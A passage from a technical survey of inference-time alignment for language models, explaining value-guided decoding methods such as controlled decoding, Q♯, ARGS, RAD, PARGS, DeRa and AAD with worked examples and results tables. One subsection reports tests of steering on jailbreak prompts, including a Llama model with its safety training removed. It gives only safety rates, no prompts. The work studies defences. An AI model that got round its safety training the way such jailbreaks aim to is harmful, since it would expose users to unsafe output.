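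The method uses only output probabilities, so it also works on models behind an API. Han and colleagues collected GPT-3.5's responses to 8,000 queries that required calls to a home-search tool, labelled each response a success or a failure, and used them to train a one-billion-parameter value model. OpenAI's API returned the five most probable next tokens, and the value model reweighted them. The success rate rose from 17.4% to 27.9% without a worked example in the prompt, and from 62.8% to 84.5% with one.

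### Mean reward or soft value

Controlled decoding and VAS take the exponential of the average reward, whereas the rule for complete replies, derived earlier, takes the average of the exponential. Zhou and colleagues use a tree with two choices to show how much these can differ. Going left always earns 0.1. Going right leads to a second choice, where the base model picks a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise.

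Suppose the base model goes left or right with equal probability, and η = 0.1. The reward on the left is always 0.1. The reward on the right is 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.05. Mean weighting multiplies the probability of going left by e¹ = 2.72 and the probability of going right by e^0.5 = 1.65. After normalization, the model goes left 62% of the time. Soft weighting uses the same factor of 2.72 for the left, but its factor for the right is 0.05 · e¹⁰ + 0.95, or about 1,102, so the model goes left only 0.2% of the time.

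The two rules agree at the second choice because the rewards there are certain, and both pick the reward of 1 more than 99.9% of the time. Mean weighting therefore earns a reward of about 0.44 overall, and soft weighting about 0.997. Mean weighting undervalues the right branch because it scores the branch as if the base model would make the second choice, when the steered model will.

| η | Mean weighting: share going left | Mean weighting: average reward | Soft weighting: share going left | Soft weighting: average reward |
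|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.11 | 50% | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 62% | 0.44 | 0.2% | 0.997 |
| 0.05 | 73% | 0.34 | about 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.11 | about 0 | 1.00 |

As η goes to 0, the model always goes left under mean weighting and earns 0.1, while under soft weighting it always goes right and earns 1. Increasing the strength of mean weighting here would first improve the reward and then reduce it almost to where it started.

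When steering is weak, using the mean reward instead of the soft value makes little difference. If the rewards vary little compared with η, the soft value is approximately the mean reward plus the variance of the reward divided by 2η, and the variance term is small. *VaLoP* (2026) relies on this approximation for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. It defines its target distribution with the soft value but estimates the mean.

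Soft weighting also has a larger KL divergence in this example. At η = 0.1, its divergence over both choices is 3.65 nats, against 1.16 for mean weighting. A fair comparison holds the divergence equal. Raising η to about 0.26 lowers soft weighting's divergence to 1.16 nats, and it still earns more than mean weighting, 0.53 against 0.44.

Zhou and colleagues also state that mean weighting ends up further from the base model than soft weighting does if the base model rarely goes left. Their calculation counts only the first choice. At the second choice, the soft-weighted model must also take an option with 5% probability, which adds log 20, or 3.0 nats, to its divergence from the base model. As η goes to 0, their claim therefore holds only if the base model goes left less than a twentieth as often as it goes right. If the base model goes left and right equally often, mean weighting stays closer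 to it.

The theorem behind controlled decoding still holds. Mean weighting is optimal when a decoder steers one token and leaves the rest of the reply to the base model. In that case, left is the better branch, since 0.1 is more than 0.05. But the decoder keeps steering after the first token. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation is more restrictive than the one over complete replies. They also note that measuring divergence over complete replies favours the fine-tuning methods in their comparison, which optimise for that measure.

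Han and colleagues go further, claiming that weighting by the base model's average reward maximises the reward of finished replies within a limit on divergence. The tree is a counterexample, because soft weighting gives a higher reward at the same divergence.

The tree example depends on a rare success that the steered model can reach reliably. When successes are common, mean weighting steers too hard instead of too weakly. With a yes/no reward, η = 0.1, and two tokens with success rates of 90% and 60%, soft weighting favours the better token by 1.5 to 1, while mean weighting favours it by 20 to 1. With success rates of 5% and 1%, soft weighting favours the better token by 5 to 1 and mean weighting by only 1.5 to 1. Lowering η further barely changes the soft ratios, which are already close to the ratio of the success rates, but the mean ratios grow without limit.

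### How Q♯ collects its data

Q♯ learns the whole distribution of final rewards that the base model would get from each prefix. The soft value for any η can be computed from that distribution. For a yes/no reward, a single probability describes the distribution, and Zhou and colleagues train the network to predict it with binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for a yes/no classifier. For graded rewards, the network predicts a histogram, with one probability for each range of scores.

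Regressing on exp(r/η) itself would be more direct. But at η = 0.1 the labels would be 1 for a failure and about 22,000 for a success, so with squared error a few lucky samples could dominate the training. The network would also be specific to one η.

To make each training example, the program picks a random switching point, say the fourth token. The current steered model writes the tokens before that point, and the base model writes the rest. Suppose the steered model writes "That is awful", the base model adds "I'm so sorry", and the reply earns a reward of 1. That reward becomes the label for "That is awful" and every longer prefix of the reply. It isn't used for shorter prefixes such as "That is", because the steered model chose the next word, and the soft value formula needs rewards from the base model's own continuations. The program adds the new examples to the old ones, retrains the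 value function, and uses the improved version to steer the model as it writes the next batch of openings.

Repeating the process matters because steering changes which prefixes the model generates. Suppose the base model opens 2% of its replies with a particular apology, and the steered model opens 60% with it. A thousand replies from the base model contain about twenty examples of that opening, too few for the value function to make reliable predictions after it. If the value function wrongly rates some odd continuation highly, steering will make that continuation more likely, and a training set from the base model alone may never correct the mistake. Generating the openings with the steered model adds those prefixes to the next training set. The idea comes from DAgger, an imitation learning method in which the learner's own actions determine the situations it is trained on.

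Zhou and colleagues prove that a version of this procedure converges to the optimum, provided the network can represent the true reward distribution. That version also chooses a random token at the switch to make sure it explores. The bound in their proof grows in proportion to the number of possible tokens, so with a vocabulary of tens of thousands it is too loose to predict how much data a real model would need.

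### Results on mathematics

Zhou and colleagues tested Q♯ on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on 500 high-school competition problems from MATH. A 1-billion-parameter model served as the value function and guided 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. CD here stands for weighting by the mean. Accuracy is the share of problems solved with a single sampled answer.

| Problems and base model | Base accuracy | CD accuracy | Q♯ accuracy | CD divergence | Q♯ divergence |
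|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The two methods differ little in accuracy. On GSM8K with Llama 3, mean weighting gains 8.7 points to Q♯'s 9.3, and on MATH with Llama 3.1 the 1.4-point gap is seven problems out of 500. They differ more in divergence, where Q♯'s figure is at most half of CD's in every row. This pattern fits the arithmetic for common successes better than it fits the tree, since the base models already solve most GSM8K problems. Zhou and colleagues also found that CD was more sensitive to η. As they raised its steering strength, its divergence rose sharply and its accuracy eventually fell below that of the unsteered model.

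Even so, the learned values are noticeably inexact. At η = 0.1, a divergence of 2.65 nats subtracts 0.265 from the objective, nearly three times the 0.093 added by the accuracy gain on GSM8K. Exact soft weighting can never score below the base model on this objective. These figures therefore suggest that Q♯ moves the model much further than the gain requires, although the sampling settings may account for part of the divergence.

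The small value function also helped much larger models. On MATH, it raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a value function with 3 billion parameters raised it to 64.1%. The older Llama 3 70B gained less, rising from 45.6% to 46.4% with the small value function and 46.7% with the larger one. When Zhou and colleagues took the most common of eight sampled answers instead of a single one, steering raised Llama 3.1 70B from 69.0% to 72.5% but lowered Llama 3 70B from 55.6% to 55.5%.

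The same value function can also judge complete solutions, which improved accuracy more than steering did but took eight times as much sampling. When the unsteered Llama 3.1 8B wrote eight solutions to each MATH problem and the value function picked the one it rated highest, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 54.0%. Picking from eight steered solutions also gave 54.0%.

Zhou and colleagues tested their training choices on problems held out from the two training sets. Accuracy is much higher on these than on the test problems, so only the differences between rows are informative.

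| Training choice | GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | MATH, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Default, one round | 82.3% | 67.4% |
| Label only the prefix at the switch | 80.5% | 64.5% |
| Score the whole vocabulary in one pass | 81.4% | 66.4% |
| Squared error instead of cross-entropy | 81.4% | 65.4% |
| Default, two rounds | 83.5% | 68.5% |

Labelling every prefix after the switch helped most, because it yields far more training examples. The second round added 1.2 and 1.1 points, and further rounds did not improve results much. The results in the table also support Han and colleagues' preference for scoring candidates one at a time. In these experiments, collecting data from the steered model therefore gave a modest improvement, about as large as the effect of the choice of loss.

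### Training on the steered model's complete replies

Iterative value refinement, the method in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), also repeats the data collection but has the steered model generate the entire reply. In the first round, the base model generates four replies to each prompt, and a value function learns to predict the final reward from each prefix, with the same loss as CD-FUDGE. In the second round, the value function trains on the steered model's replies.

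In the second round, the value function's labels measure how well the steered model does from a prefix, whereas Q♯'s labels always describe the base model. In the tree, this corrects the error caused by mean weighting. After the first round, the steered model still favours the left branch, but it goes right 38% of the time and then almost always gets a reward of 1, so the second round values the right branch at nearly 1. The soft value of that branch is only 0.70, because it subtracts the KL penalty for forcing an outcome that the base model produces one time in twenty. Iterative refinement leaves that penalty out, so it can make the model move far from the base model for a small gain in reward.

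Liu and colleagues compared the methods on summarization and dialogue. The scores below come from the same reward model that supplied the training labels. Every method used the same search over blocks of tokens. The FUDGE and VAS figures for dialogue are approximate.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 4.05 | 2.7 |
| VAS | 4.15 | 2.7 |
| Iterative refinement, one round | 4.25 | 2.8 |
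| Iterative refinement, two rounds | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The unsteered model scored 3.2 on summaries. The one-round version has the same loss as the FUDGE baseline, so its lead over FUDGE presumably comes from training on four replies per prompt. A fifth reply added little. The second round made a clear difference in dialogue but almost none on summaries, and a third raised the dialogue score only to 3.15. As an independent judge of the dialogues, GPT-4 preferred the fully refined version to the unsteered model 77.5% of the time, compared with 68.5% for VAS and 64.9% for FUDGE. Liu and colleagues put the training computation at eight times that of FUDGE or VAS, consistent with four times the replies and twice the rounds.

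They also moved value functions between models. One trained with a 3-billion-parameter Llama improved the 1-billion and 8-billion versions by about as much as it improved the 3-billion one. Mudgal and colleagues also report that their value function transferred to a base model that wasn't used in its training.

Liu and colleagues also tested value functions on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They trained one value function on replies from the standard Llama 3 8B and another on replies from a version with its safety training removed, then used each to steer both models.

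| Steered model | No steering | Values from the standard model | Values from the uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Llama 3 8B | 92.9% safe | 96.1% | 97.5% |
| Uncensored Llama 3 8B | 65.3% safe | 81.0% | 86.2% |

The standard model did slightly better with values learned from the uncensored model's replies than with values learned from its own. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the uncensored model's replies are more varied. A related explanation is that the standard model gives an unsafe reply only about 7% of the time, so its own replies contain few examples of what to avoid. The difference amounts to about three of the 200 test prompts. The uncensored model did better with values learned from its own replies, by about ten prompts.

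### Newer ways to train the value

Hu and colleagues, who steer only some tokens, object to the loss used in both CD-FUDGE and iterative refinement because it pushes the predicted value of every prefix of a reply towards the same final reward, even though only some tokens made the reply good. They found that value functions trained this way gave nearly the same score to every token beyond the first few positions. Such scores can't steer the model, because only differences between the candidate tokens' scores affect the probabilities.

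Their alternative is to require only that the average prediction over a reply match its reward:

( average of V over all prefixes of y − r(x, y) )²

The network can then give high scores to some prefixes and low scores to others. The table shows the results of steering every token, on harmful requests and on ordinary instructions. A separate reward model scored the responses, with 100 prompts for each test.

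| Base model and prompts | Base | Every prefix matches the reward | The average matches the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, harmful requests | −6.47 | 12.99 | 16.25 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, instructions | 1.81 | 3.13 | 5.53 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, harmful requests | −21.17 | −6.37 | −3.78 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | −17.96 | −12.43 | −8.52 |

The new loss did better in all four tests, but it has weaker theoretical support. With enough data, the older loss, which fits the prediction at every prefix to the final reward, recovers the average reward from that prefix even when the labels are noisy. The new loss doesn't, because it fits only the average of the predictions. For a rude reply with a reward of 0, predictions of 0.6, 0.4, −0.3 and −0.7 give a loss of zero, and so do four zeros. The true values generally don't give a loss of zero, since a reply that starts out promising and ends badly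 has an average value above 0. The network therefore learns something closer to a score for each token's contribution than to a forecast of the reward. The training replies also came from existing datasets rather than from the models being steered, so the tests didn't meet the conditions that the older loss's convergence proof assumes.

Other recent work suggests that the value model can be small. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) uses 50,000 prompts for a task of writing Python test cases, with one reply to each sampled from the base model. It trains a small network that takes as input 896 numbers from the hidden states of a frozen 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. *KARL* (2026) describes agents that look up information over many steps, with a 4-billion-parameter model predicting the chance of success after every token. Training skips tokens that the agent didn't write, such as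 search results. The value model learned from the runs of an agent already trained with reinforcement learning, so here steering is added on top of fine-tuning. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) applies a similar value model to the written reasoning of models that control robots and vehicles. It stores the computation for the prefix that candidates share, so scoring them one by one takes less computation, with a single pass for each.

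*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) describes several losses for learning the soft value itself. One family trains the network to satisfy the soft Bellman equation from each token to the next. Another trains it so that the distribution it implies over prefixes matches that of the ideal steered distribution, and a third trains a yes/no classifier that reveals the ratio between two distributions. The paper measures the quality of a value function by its Bellman error, the amount by which its predictions violate the soft Bellman equation. A perfect value function has zero error. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) also trains towards the soft value, for models that generate text or proteins by filling in masked positions. It learns the value in advance because estimating it afresh during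 generation takes a lot of computation.

Fitting a value function doesn't always work. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that standard controlled decoding failed to improve Llama 3 8B Instruct on 1,000 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Changing the reward model, the steering strength and the architecture didn't help, and neither did a larger training set, although more data had helped Han and colleagues. The paper attributes the failure to a value function that gives no meaningful estimate of the final reward. One cause could be that the training data were a fixed set, which may not match the replies the steered model writes. Another could be that an instruction-tuned model's replies differ too little in reward for the network to tell them apart. Han and colleagues checked their value function by sampling ten completions from held-out partial answers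 and comparing their average reward with the prediction. Running this check on partial answers from both the base model and the steered one could help separate the two explanations.

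## Steering with reward models and model pairs

Steering methods can score candidate tokens with a reward model or with a pair of language models, one from before preference training and one from after. Either might replace a learned value function, which takes thousands of scored replies and a separate training run. Many operators already have access to one or the other, since anyone who has run RLHF has a reward model and developers of open models often publish both versions.

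### Reward models on unfinished text

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, use the reward model as it stands. At each step, their decoder takes the base model's k most probable tokens, appends each to the prefix, and passes the result to the reward model as if it were a finished reply:

score(z) = log π_ref(z | s) + w · r(s followed by z)

The decoder picks the token with the highest score or samples according to the scores. This is the controlled-decoding rule with a reward model in place of the value function and the steering strength written as w.

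Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using a reward model whose scores matched human preferences on 74.58% of held-out pairs. With ten candidates per step, the average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding, and GPT-4 rated ARGS's reply as good as or better than the greedy one 64.33% of the time. Neither figure is strong evidence, because the average reward comes from the same reward model that steered the decoding, and the GPT-4 figure counts ties as wins for ARGS.

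Raising the weight w increased the reward up to a point and then reduced it, even though the same reward model was used for both steering and scoring. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favours short-term rewards over the coherence of the whole reply. ARGS is still a common baseline, and *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) runs it with 25 candidates and weights of 0.5 and 1.

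In *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (RAD), Deng and Raffel (2023) train a copy of GPT-2 small as a reward model for steering. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so adding a token doesn't change its computations for earlier tokens. The decoder can store those results, and the reward model then processes only the new token for each candidate. With 20 candidates per step and a 100-token reply, it processes 2,000 tokens instead of about 100,000. The stored results take up GPU memory, which limits how many replies the system can generate at once.

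RAD also differs from ARGS in its training loss:

Σ_t t · ( r̂(first t tokens of y) − r(x, y) )² / Σ_t t

Here r̂ is the prediction, and r(x, y) is a human rating between 0 and 1 for the whole text. Every prefix gets the rating of the finished text as its label, as in FUDGE, but later prefixes have more weight, so in a text of 20 tokens the last prefix has 20 times the weight of the first. RAD's reward model is therefore a value function fitted to recorded text.

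On prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, RAD produced the least toxic continuations of all the methods compared, and its balance between toxicity and fluency matched that of methods that retrain GPT-2 Large. Deng and Raffel estimate that decoding with RAD takes 3.4 times as much computation as ordinary decoding for GPT-2 Large, but only 1.03 times as much for a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, because the reward model stays the same size.

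### Why a prefix score can be meaningless

Most reward models learn from pairs of finished replies, one of which people preferred. Training minimises

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where y_w is the preferred reply, y_l is the other one, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u) turns the difference in scores into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry loss, and no unfinished reply appears in it. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model can minimise this loss while giving prefixes any scores whatever. In their extreme case, every prefix scores 0 and only the finished reply gets its proper reward. Steering with that model would change nothing until the last token. In the shop example, "That is awful" and "That is your" would get the same score.

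The theorem shows that the loss permits arbitrary prefix scores, but a real network's scores aren't random. The network applies what it learned from finished replies, so it may reward a sympathetic word or penalise a text that stops mid-sentence. These scores can be useful, since ARGS clearly beat the unsteered model in Rashid and colleagues' own summarisation test. Rashid and colleagues also list RAD among the methods whose prefix scores can be arbitrary, but the theorem doesn't cover RAD because its loss includes every prefix.

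Their remedy, PARGS, keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but trains the reward model on prefixes. It cuts both replies in a pair to the same length and labels the prefix of the preferred reply as preferred. They argue that, with unlimited data, the difference between two prefix scores determines the probability that the first prefix leads to the better reply.

A single score per prefix can't always show which of two prefixes is more likely to lead to the better reply. Suppose prefix A always leads to a reply of quality 3, prefix B leads to quality 2 with 60% probability and quality 5 otherwise, and prefix C leads to quality 4 with 60% probability and quality 1 otherwise. If people always prefer the better reply, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. No three scores can put A above B, B above C, and C above A.

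The PARGS rule also differs from the exact one. Rashid and colleagues prove that its next-token probabilities are proportional to a ratio of two KL-regularised optima, one for prefixes of the current length and one for prefixes one token shorter. They accept this difference because the exact rule requires a sum over all possible endings. The table gives average rewards from a separate reward model on 100 prompts per task.

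| Method | Summaries | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered sampling | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| ARGS (greedy) | 1.57 | 0.01 |
| PARGS, greedy | 2.06 | 0.21 |
| PARGS, sampling | 2.36 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.2 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.57 |
| PPO | 2.41 | – |

Comparing the two greedy rows is the fairest way to measure what training on prefixes adds. PARGS leads by 0.49 on summaries and 0.20 on instructions. Each score has a standard error of about 0.2 on summaries and 0.12 on instructions, so the benefit is probably real but not large. DPO scores below the unsteered model on instructions, which suggests a poor training run. On a dialogue task with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, GPT-4 preferred PARGS to DPO in only 27% of comparisons, and 14% were ties.

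### The difference between two models

A fine-tuned language model also contains a score for each token. Taking the logarithm of the exact steering rule gives

log π*(z | s) − log π_ref(z | s) = [ Q_η(s, z) − V_η(s) ] / η

If fine-tuning has reached the optimum, the tuned model is π*. Each token's soft advantage divided by η is then the tuned model's log-probability for that token minus the untuned model's, which an operator can compute without knowing the reward.

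Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO learns a Q-function, even though it trains on whole replies and never fits a value function. They prove that each token-level reward has exactly one optimal Q-function, and that η times the token log-ratio can represent any reward, up to changes that leave people's preferences and the best policy the same.

DPO's loss compares total scores for finished replies, just as a reward model's does. Unlike an ordinary reward model, though, a language model trained with DPO cannot assign arbitrary scores to prefixes, because its next-token probabilities must sum to one after every prefix. The probability of each prefix is therefore the sum of the probabilities of the complete replies that begin with it, and these prefix probabilities determine each token's score.

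The result assumes that training finds the optimum, which a finite dataset doesn't guarantee. As a check, Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and inserted two errors, a salary of "250k" and a "management position". The log-ratios of a DPO-trained model changed much more at the wrong words than elsewhere. This is encouraging, but the example was hand-picked.

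The log-ratio can come from one pair of models and steer another. Suppose the shop uses a large model and has two small ones, one tuned for politeness and one not. With invented numbers:

| Token after "That is" | Large model | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Log-ratio | Large model, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.465 |
| your | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −1.39 | 0.070 |
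| awful | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.92 | 0.465 |

For "awful", the ratio of the small models' probabilities is 0.50/0.20 = 2.5, so its weight in the large model becomes 0.20 × 2.5 = 0.5. The weights for "not" and "your" are 0.5 and 0.075. Dividing each weight by the total of 1.075 gives the last column. If the small model reached its optimum at η = 0.1, choosing "your" lowers the soft value by 0.14, while the advantages of "not" and "awful" are 0 and +0.09. Doubling the log-ratios strengthens the steering and raises the probability of "awful" to 71%.

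The weights total 1.075 because the small models' advantages are measured against the small untuned model's token probabilities. Applied to that model, the same ratios would give weights that sum to exactly 1. Rescaling corrects the total for this token, but the correction varies from prefix to prefix, so the probabilities of complete replies differ from those that tuning the large model would produce. The log-ratio is also a forecast based only on how the small model would continue, although the large model generates the reply. After "awful", the small model may nearly always apologise while the large one sometimes turns sarcastic.

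### Small pairs that steer large models

*DExperts* (2021) introduced the arithmetic before this theory existed. It fine-tunes an "expert" on desirable text and an "anti-expert" on undesirable text, then adds the difference between their logits to the base model's. This difference measures how much each token raises the log-odds that the text came from the desirable collection, much as GeDi does with one model and two labels. It isn't an advantage over an untuned model, because both models were fine-tuned. Decoding takes two to three times as long as with the base model alone, depending on the size of the experts.

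*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) presents emulated fine-tuning, which uses a small model's log-ratio to approximate the effect of tuning a large one. A large model's log-ratio can also be applied to a small model. Liu, Guo and colleagues explain in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) that the 2023 paper used these combinations mainly to study what pretraining and fine-tuning each contribute at different scales.

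*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) uses the same rule as a practical substitute for tuning. Steering the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a pair of 7-billion-parameter models closed 88% of the gap to Meta's tuned chat version on tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety. The method also adapted models to code, question answering and mathematics, and it improved GPT-3.5's knowledge of recent events, even though OpenAI doesn't release that model's weights.

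These methods still require fine-tuning, but of a smaller model. Someone has to collect the data, run the training and check the result. The large model doesn't need to be updated, and an operator can use one small pair with several large models if they all share a vocabulary. The operator can skip training if someone else has already trained and published a suitable pair.

On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding (OPAD) is an exception because it needs no tuned model. *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes how OPAD makes a pair from a single model by running it with and without extra instructions in the prompt. The log-ratio measures how much the instructions favour each continuation. OPAD can amplify only what the model already does when instructed. The paper also criticises OPAD for requiring invasive changes to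 generation and three separate distributions at every step.

Log-ratios can also rank longer stretches of text. As with complete replies, summing the advantages along a prefix cancels the intermediate values:

η log( π*(prefix | x) / π_ref(prefix | x) ) = V_η(prefix) − V_η(x)

The pair therefore supplies an implicit value function. In *Weak-to-Strong Search*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a frozen large model write candidate passages and kept those with the highest log-ratio under a small pair, the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model and its untuned version. Steering raised the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9% for Llama 3 70B Instruct and from 16.0% to 20.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. The small models themselves won only about 10% of the time, so a small pair can improve the output of a model that writes better than either of them.

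### Rewards made of token scores

A reward model can have the same built-in constraint as a tuned language model. *GenARM* (2024) trains an autoregressive reward model, which has the architecture of a language model and outputs a probability for each possible next token. *PARM* (2025) gives the definition:

r(x, y) = Σ_t log π_θ( y_t | x, first t − 1 tokens of y )

The training data are pairs of replies with a label for the better one, as for an ordinary reward model. During decoding, the reward model scores the whole vocabulary in one pass, and the next token follows

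π(z | s) ∝ π_ref(z | s) · π_θ(z | s)^(1/η)

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) presents GenARM as a solution to the problem of applying full-response reward models to partial text. GenARM does remove the arbitrariness that Rashid and colleagues identified. Because π_θ is a proper distribution, the score of a prefix equals the log of the sum of exp(r) over all its possible endings. The exact rule, however, weights each ending in the sum by its probability under the base model. GenARM can therefore give a prefix a high score because of excellent endings that the base model would almost never write.

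Later versions deal with competing goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. GenARM trains one reward model per goal and adds their scores using weights that the user chooses. PARM trains a single reward model and uses the user's weights to adjust its parameters. *UniARM* (2026) continues the work towards a unified reward model for all goals.

*Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (2024) combines the log-ratio of a model pair with an explicit value function trained on preference data. Either can reweight tokens or rank longer chunks of text. Berdoz and colleagues summarise the combined method as using the pair to guide the sampling of each chunk and the explicit value function to choose among the finished chunks. This division makes sense computationally, because the pair scores the whole vocabulary at once, while the explicit value function runs only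 on a few candidates.

### Changing the KL weight after training

When the pair and the base model are the same size, the log-ratio can adjust the effect of fine-tuning after training. Choosing η for RLHF normally requires training several models. Decoding-time realignment (DeRa), by Liu, Guo and colleagues, instead uses one tuned model and its untuned starting point to approximate the results of training with other values of η.

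Suppose training used η and the operator wants to know what η/c would have given. For complete replies, the answer is exact:

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · ( π_tuned(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )^c

The log-ratio is r/η plus a constant, so multiplying it by c gives c·r/η, which is the reward divided by the new KL weight. The only assumption is that the tuned model is optimal for the original weight. But sampling from this distribution would again require a sum over all replies, so DeRa applies the formula to each token. In practice that means mixing the two models' logits:

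new logits = c · tuned logits + (1 − c) · untuned logits

Setting c = 0 gives the untuned model, and c = 1 gives the tuned one. Values between 0 and 1 blend the two, and values above 1 extrapolate beyond the tuned model.

The token-level version is exact at c = 0 and c = 1, and for any token after which the reward is already certain. Otherwise it is an approximation, because the soft value depends on η. Suppose the base model opens with A or B equally often. A always leads to a reward of 0.5, while B leads to a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. A model tuned at η = 1 opens with B 53% of the time. Using c = 10 to imitate η = 0.1 raises this to 77%, but a model trained to the optimum at η = 0.1 would open with B 98.7% of the time. DeRa underrates B because its log-ratio comes from the model tuned at η = 1, which still often fails after B. Raising a classifier's forecast to a power causes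 the same error.

In tests, the approximation worked better than that example might suggest. Liu, Guo and colleagues tuned a summarisation model at η = 0.1, then used DeRa to imitate penalty weights from 0.2 to 0.01. For comparison, they trained a separate model at each weight. PaLM 2, a large Google model, judged the summaries. DeRa and the retrained models performed similarly across the range, including at c = 10, and both sets of results showed that the original penalty had been too strong.

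Extrapolating too far can make the output worse. In another task, a model had to rewrite arguments for and against a proposal without adding claims. Raising c to 2 reduced the invented content, but at c = 5 the model copied the arguments word for word and added stray characters.

DeRa runs two models of the same size, which doubles decoding time and memory. Its inventors therefore also recommend using it to find a promising KL weight before training one final model at that weight. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) shortens this last step by training a model to reproduce DeRa's mixed distribution directly.

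### Choosing the token with the highest log-ratio

As c grows, DeRa's rule approaches choosing the token with the highest log-ratio. Alignment-Aware Decoding (AAD), by Berdoz and colleagues, chooses this way at every step, subject to a restriction. They argue that even in a perfectly tuned model, the KL penalty can keep a mediocre reply more probable than a better one if the base model strongly favours the mediocre one. Using only the log-ratio removes the base model's preference.

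Without a restriction, this would produce nonsense. A token whose probability rose from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand has a log-ratio of 2.3, well above the 0.92 for "awful" in the shop example. AAD therefore considers only tokens that are at least a tenth as probable as the tuned model's most likely token. All three tokens in the example meet this threshold, and AAD picks "awful".

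Berdoz and colleagues tuned models with DPO on a tenth of the available preference data and scored the output with reward models trained on more data. On one dataset, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.68 with greedy decoding, 0.85 with best-of-2 and 2.21 with AAD. A baseline they call a variation of emulated fine-tuning scored 1.04. It uses the untuned model as both base and reference and multiplies the log-ratio by 4, so it is the same as DeRa with c = 4.

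Human raters also preferred AAD, but by a smaller margin. They chose it over greedy decoding of the DPO model in 58.7% of comparisons and over the DeRa-like baseline in 70.8%. If the study's 502 judgments were divided evenly among its four baselines, 58.7% is only about two standard errors above 50%. A test on two publicly released OLMo 2 models, which had much more preference training, gave stronger support. GPT-4 Turbo preferred AAD to greedy decoding 71.5% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter model and 75.2% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

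AAD had mixed results with models tuned by PPO. Berdoz and colleagues explain that PPO optimises against an external reward model and doesn't preserve the probability gap that AAD uses. In theory, the log-ratio is an advantage for any model that reaches the KL-regularised optimum, whatever the training method. The mixed results may therefore mean that PPO left those models some way from the optimum, particularly on tokens it rarely sampled during training.

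AAD needs two models at every step, but its output can serve as training data. Berdoz and colleagues paired AAD's replies with ordinary samples from the DPO model, labeled AAD's replies as preferred, and ran DPO again. After two rounds, using standard decoding, a model that had started with a tenth of the human preference data nearly matched one trained on all of it.

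## Using the value during generation

A decoder can use a learned value to adjust the probability of each candidate token, to choose among longer passages, or to copy promising partial replies and drop weak ones. It can also steer only a few tokens. The choice affects how much compute generation takes and how much a wrong value harms the output.

### Reweighting one token at a time

Suppose the shop's reply so far reads "That is awful, I'm". The decoder keeps only the k most probable next tokens and applies the controlled-decoding rule to them, multiplying each base probability by exp(λV) and rescaling. With invented numbers, k = 3 and λ = 3:

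| Next token | Base probability | Value | Weight | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.60 | 0.95 | 10.4 | 0.68 |
| sorry | 0.25 | 0.97 | 4.6 | 0.30 |
| not | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Pruning removed the tokens that held the other 5% of the base probability. Real systems keep more candidates. Hu and colleagues use 10, and Zhou and colleagues found that scoring the top 20 worked about as well as scoring the whole vocabulary.

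Zhou and colleagues call a value network Q-type if it scores the whole vocabulary in one pass, and V-type if it scores one extended prefix at a time. A Q-type network can keep the architecture of an ordinary language model. A naive V-type implementation needs a separate pass for each candidate. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by feeding in the prefix and all 20 candidates together and changing the attention mask so that the prefix can influence each candidate but the candidates cannot influence each other. One pass then gives the same 20 values as 20 separate passes.

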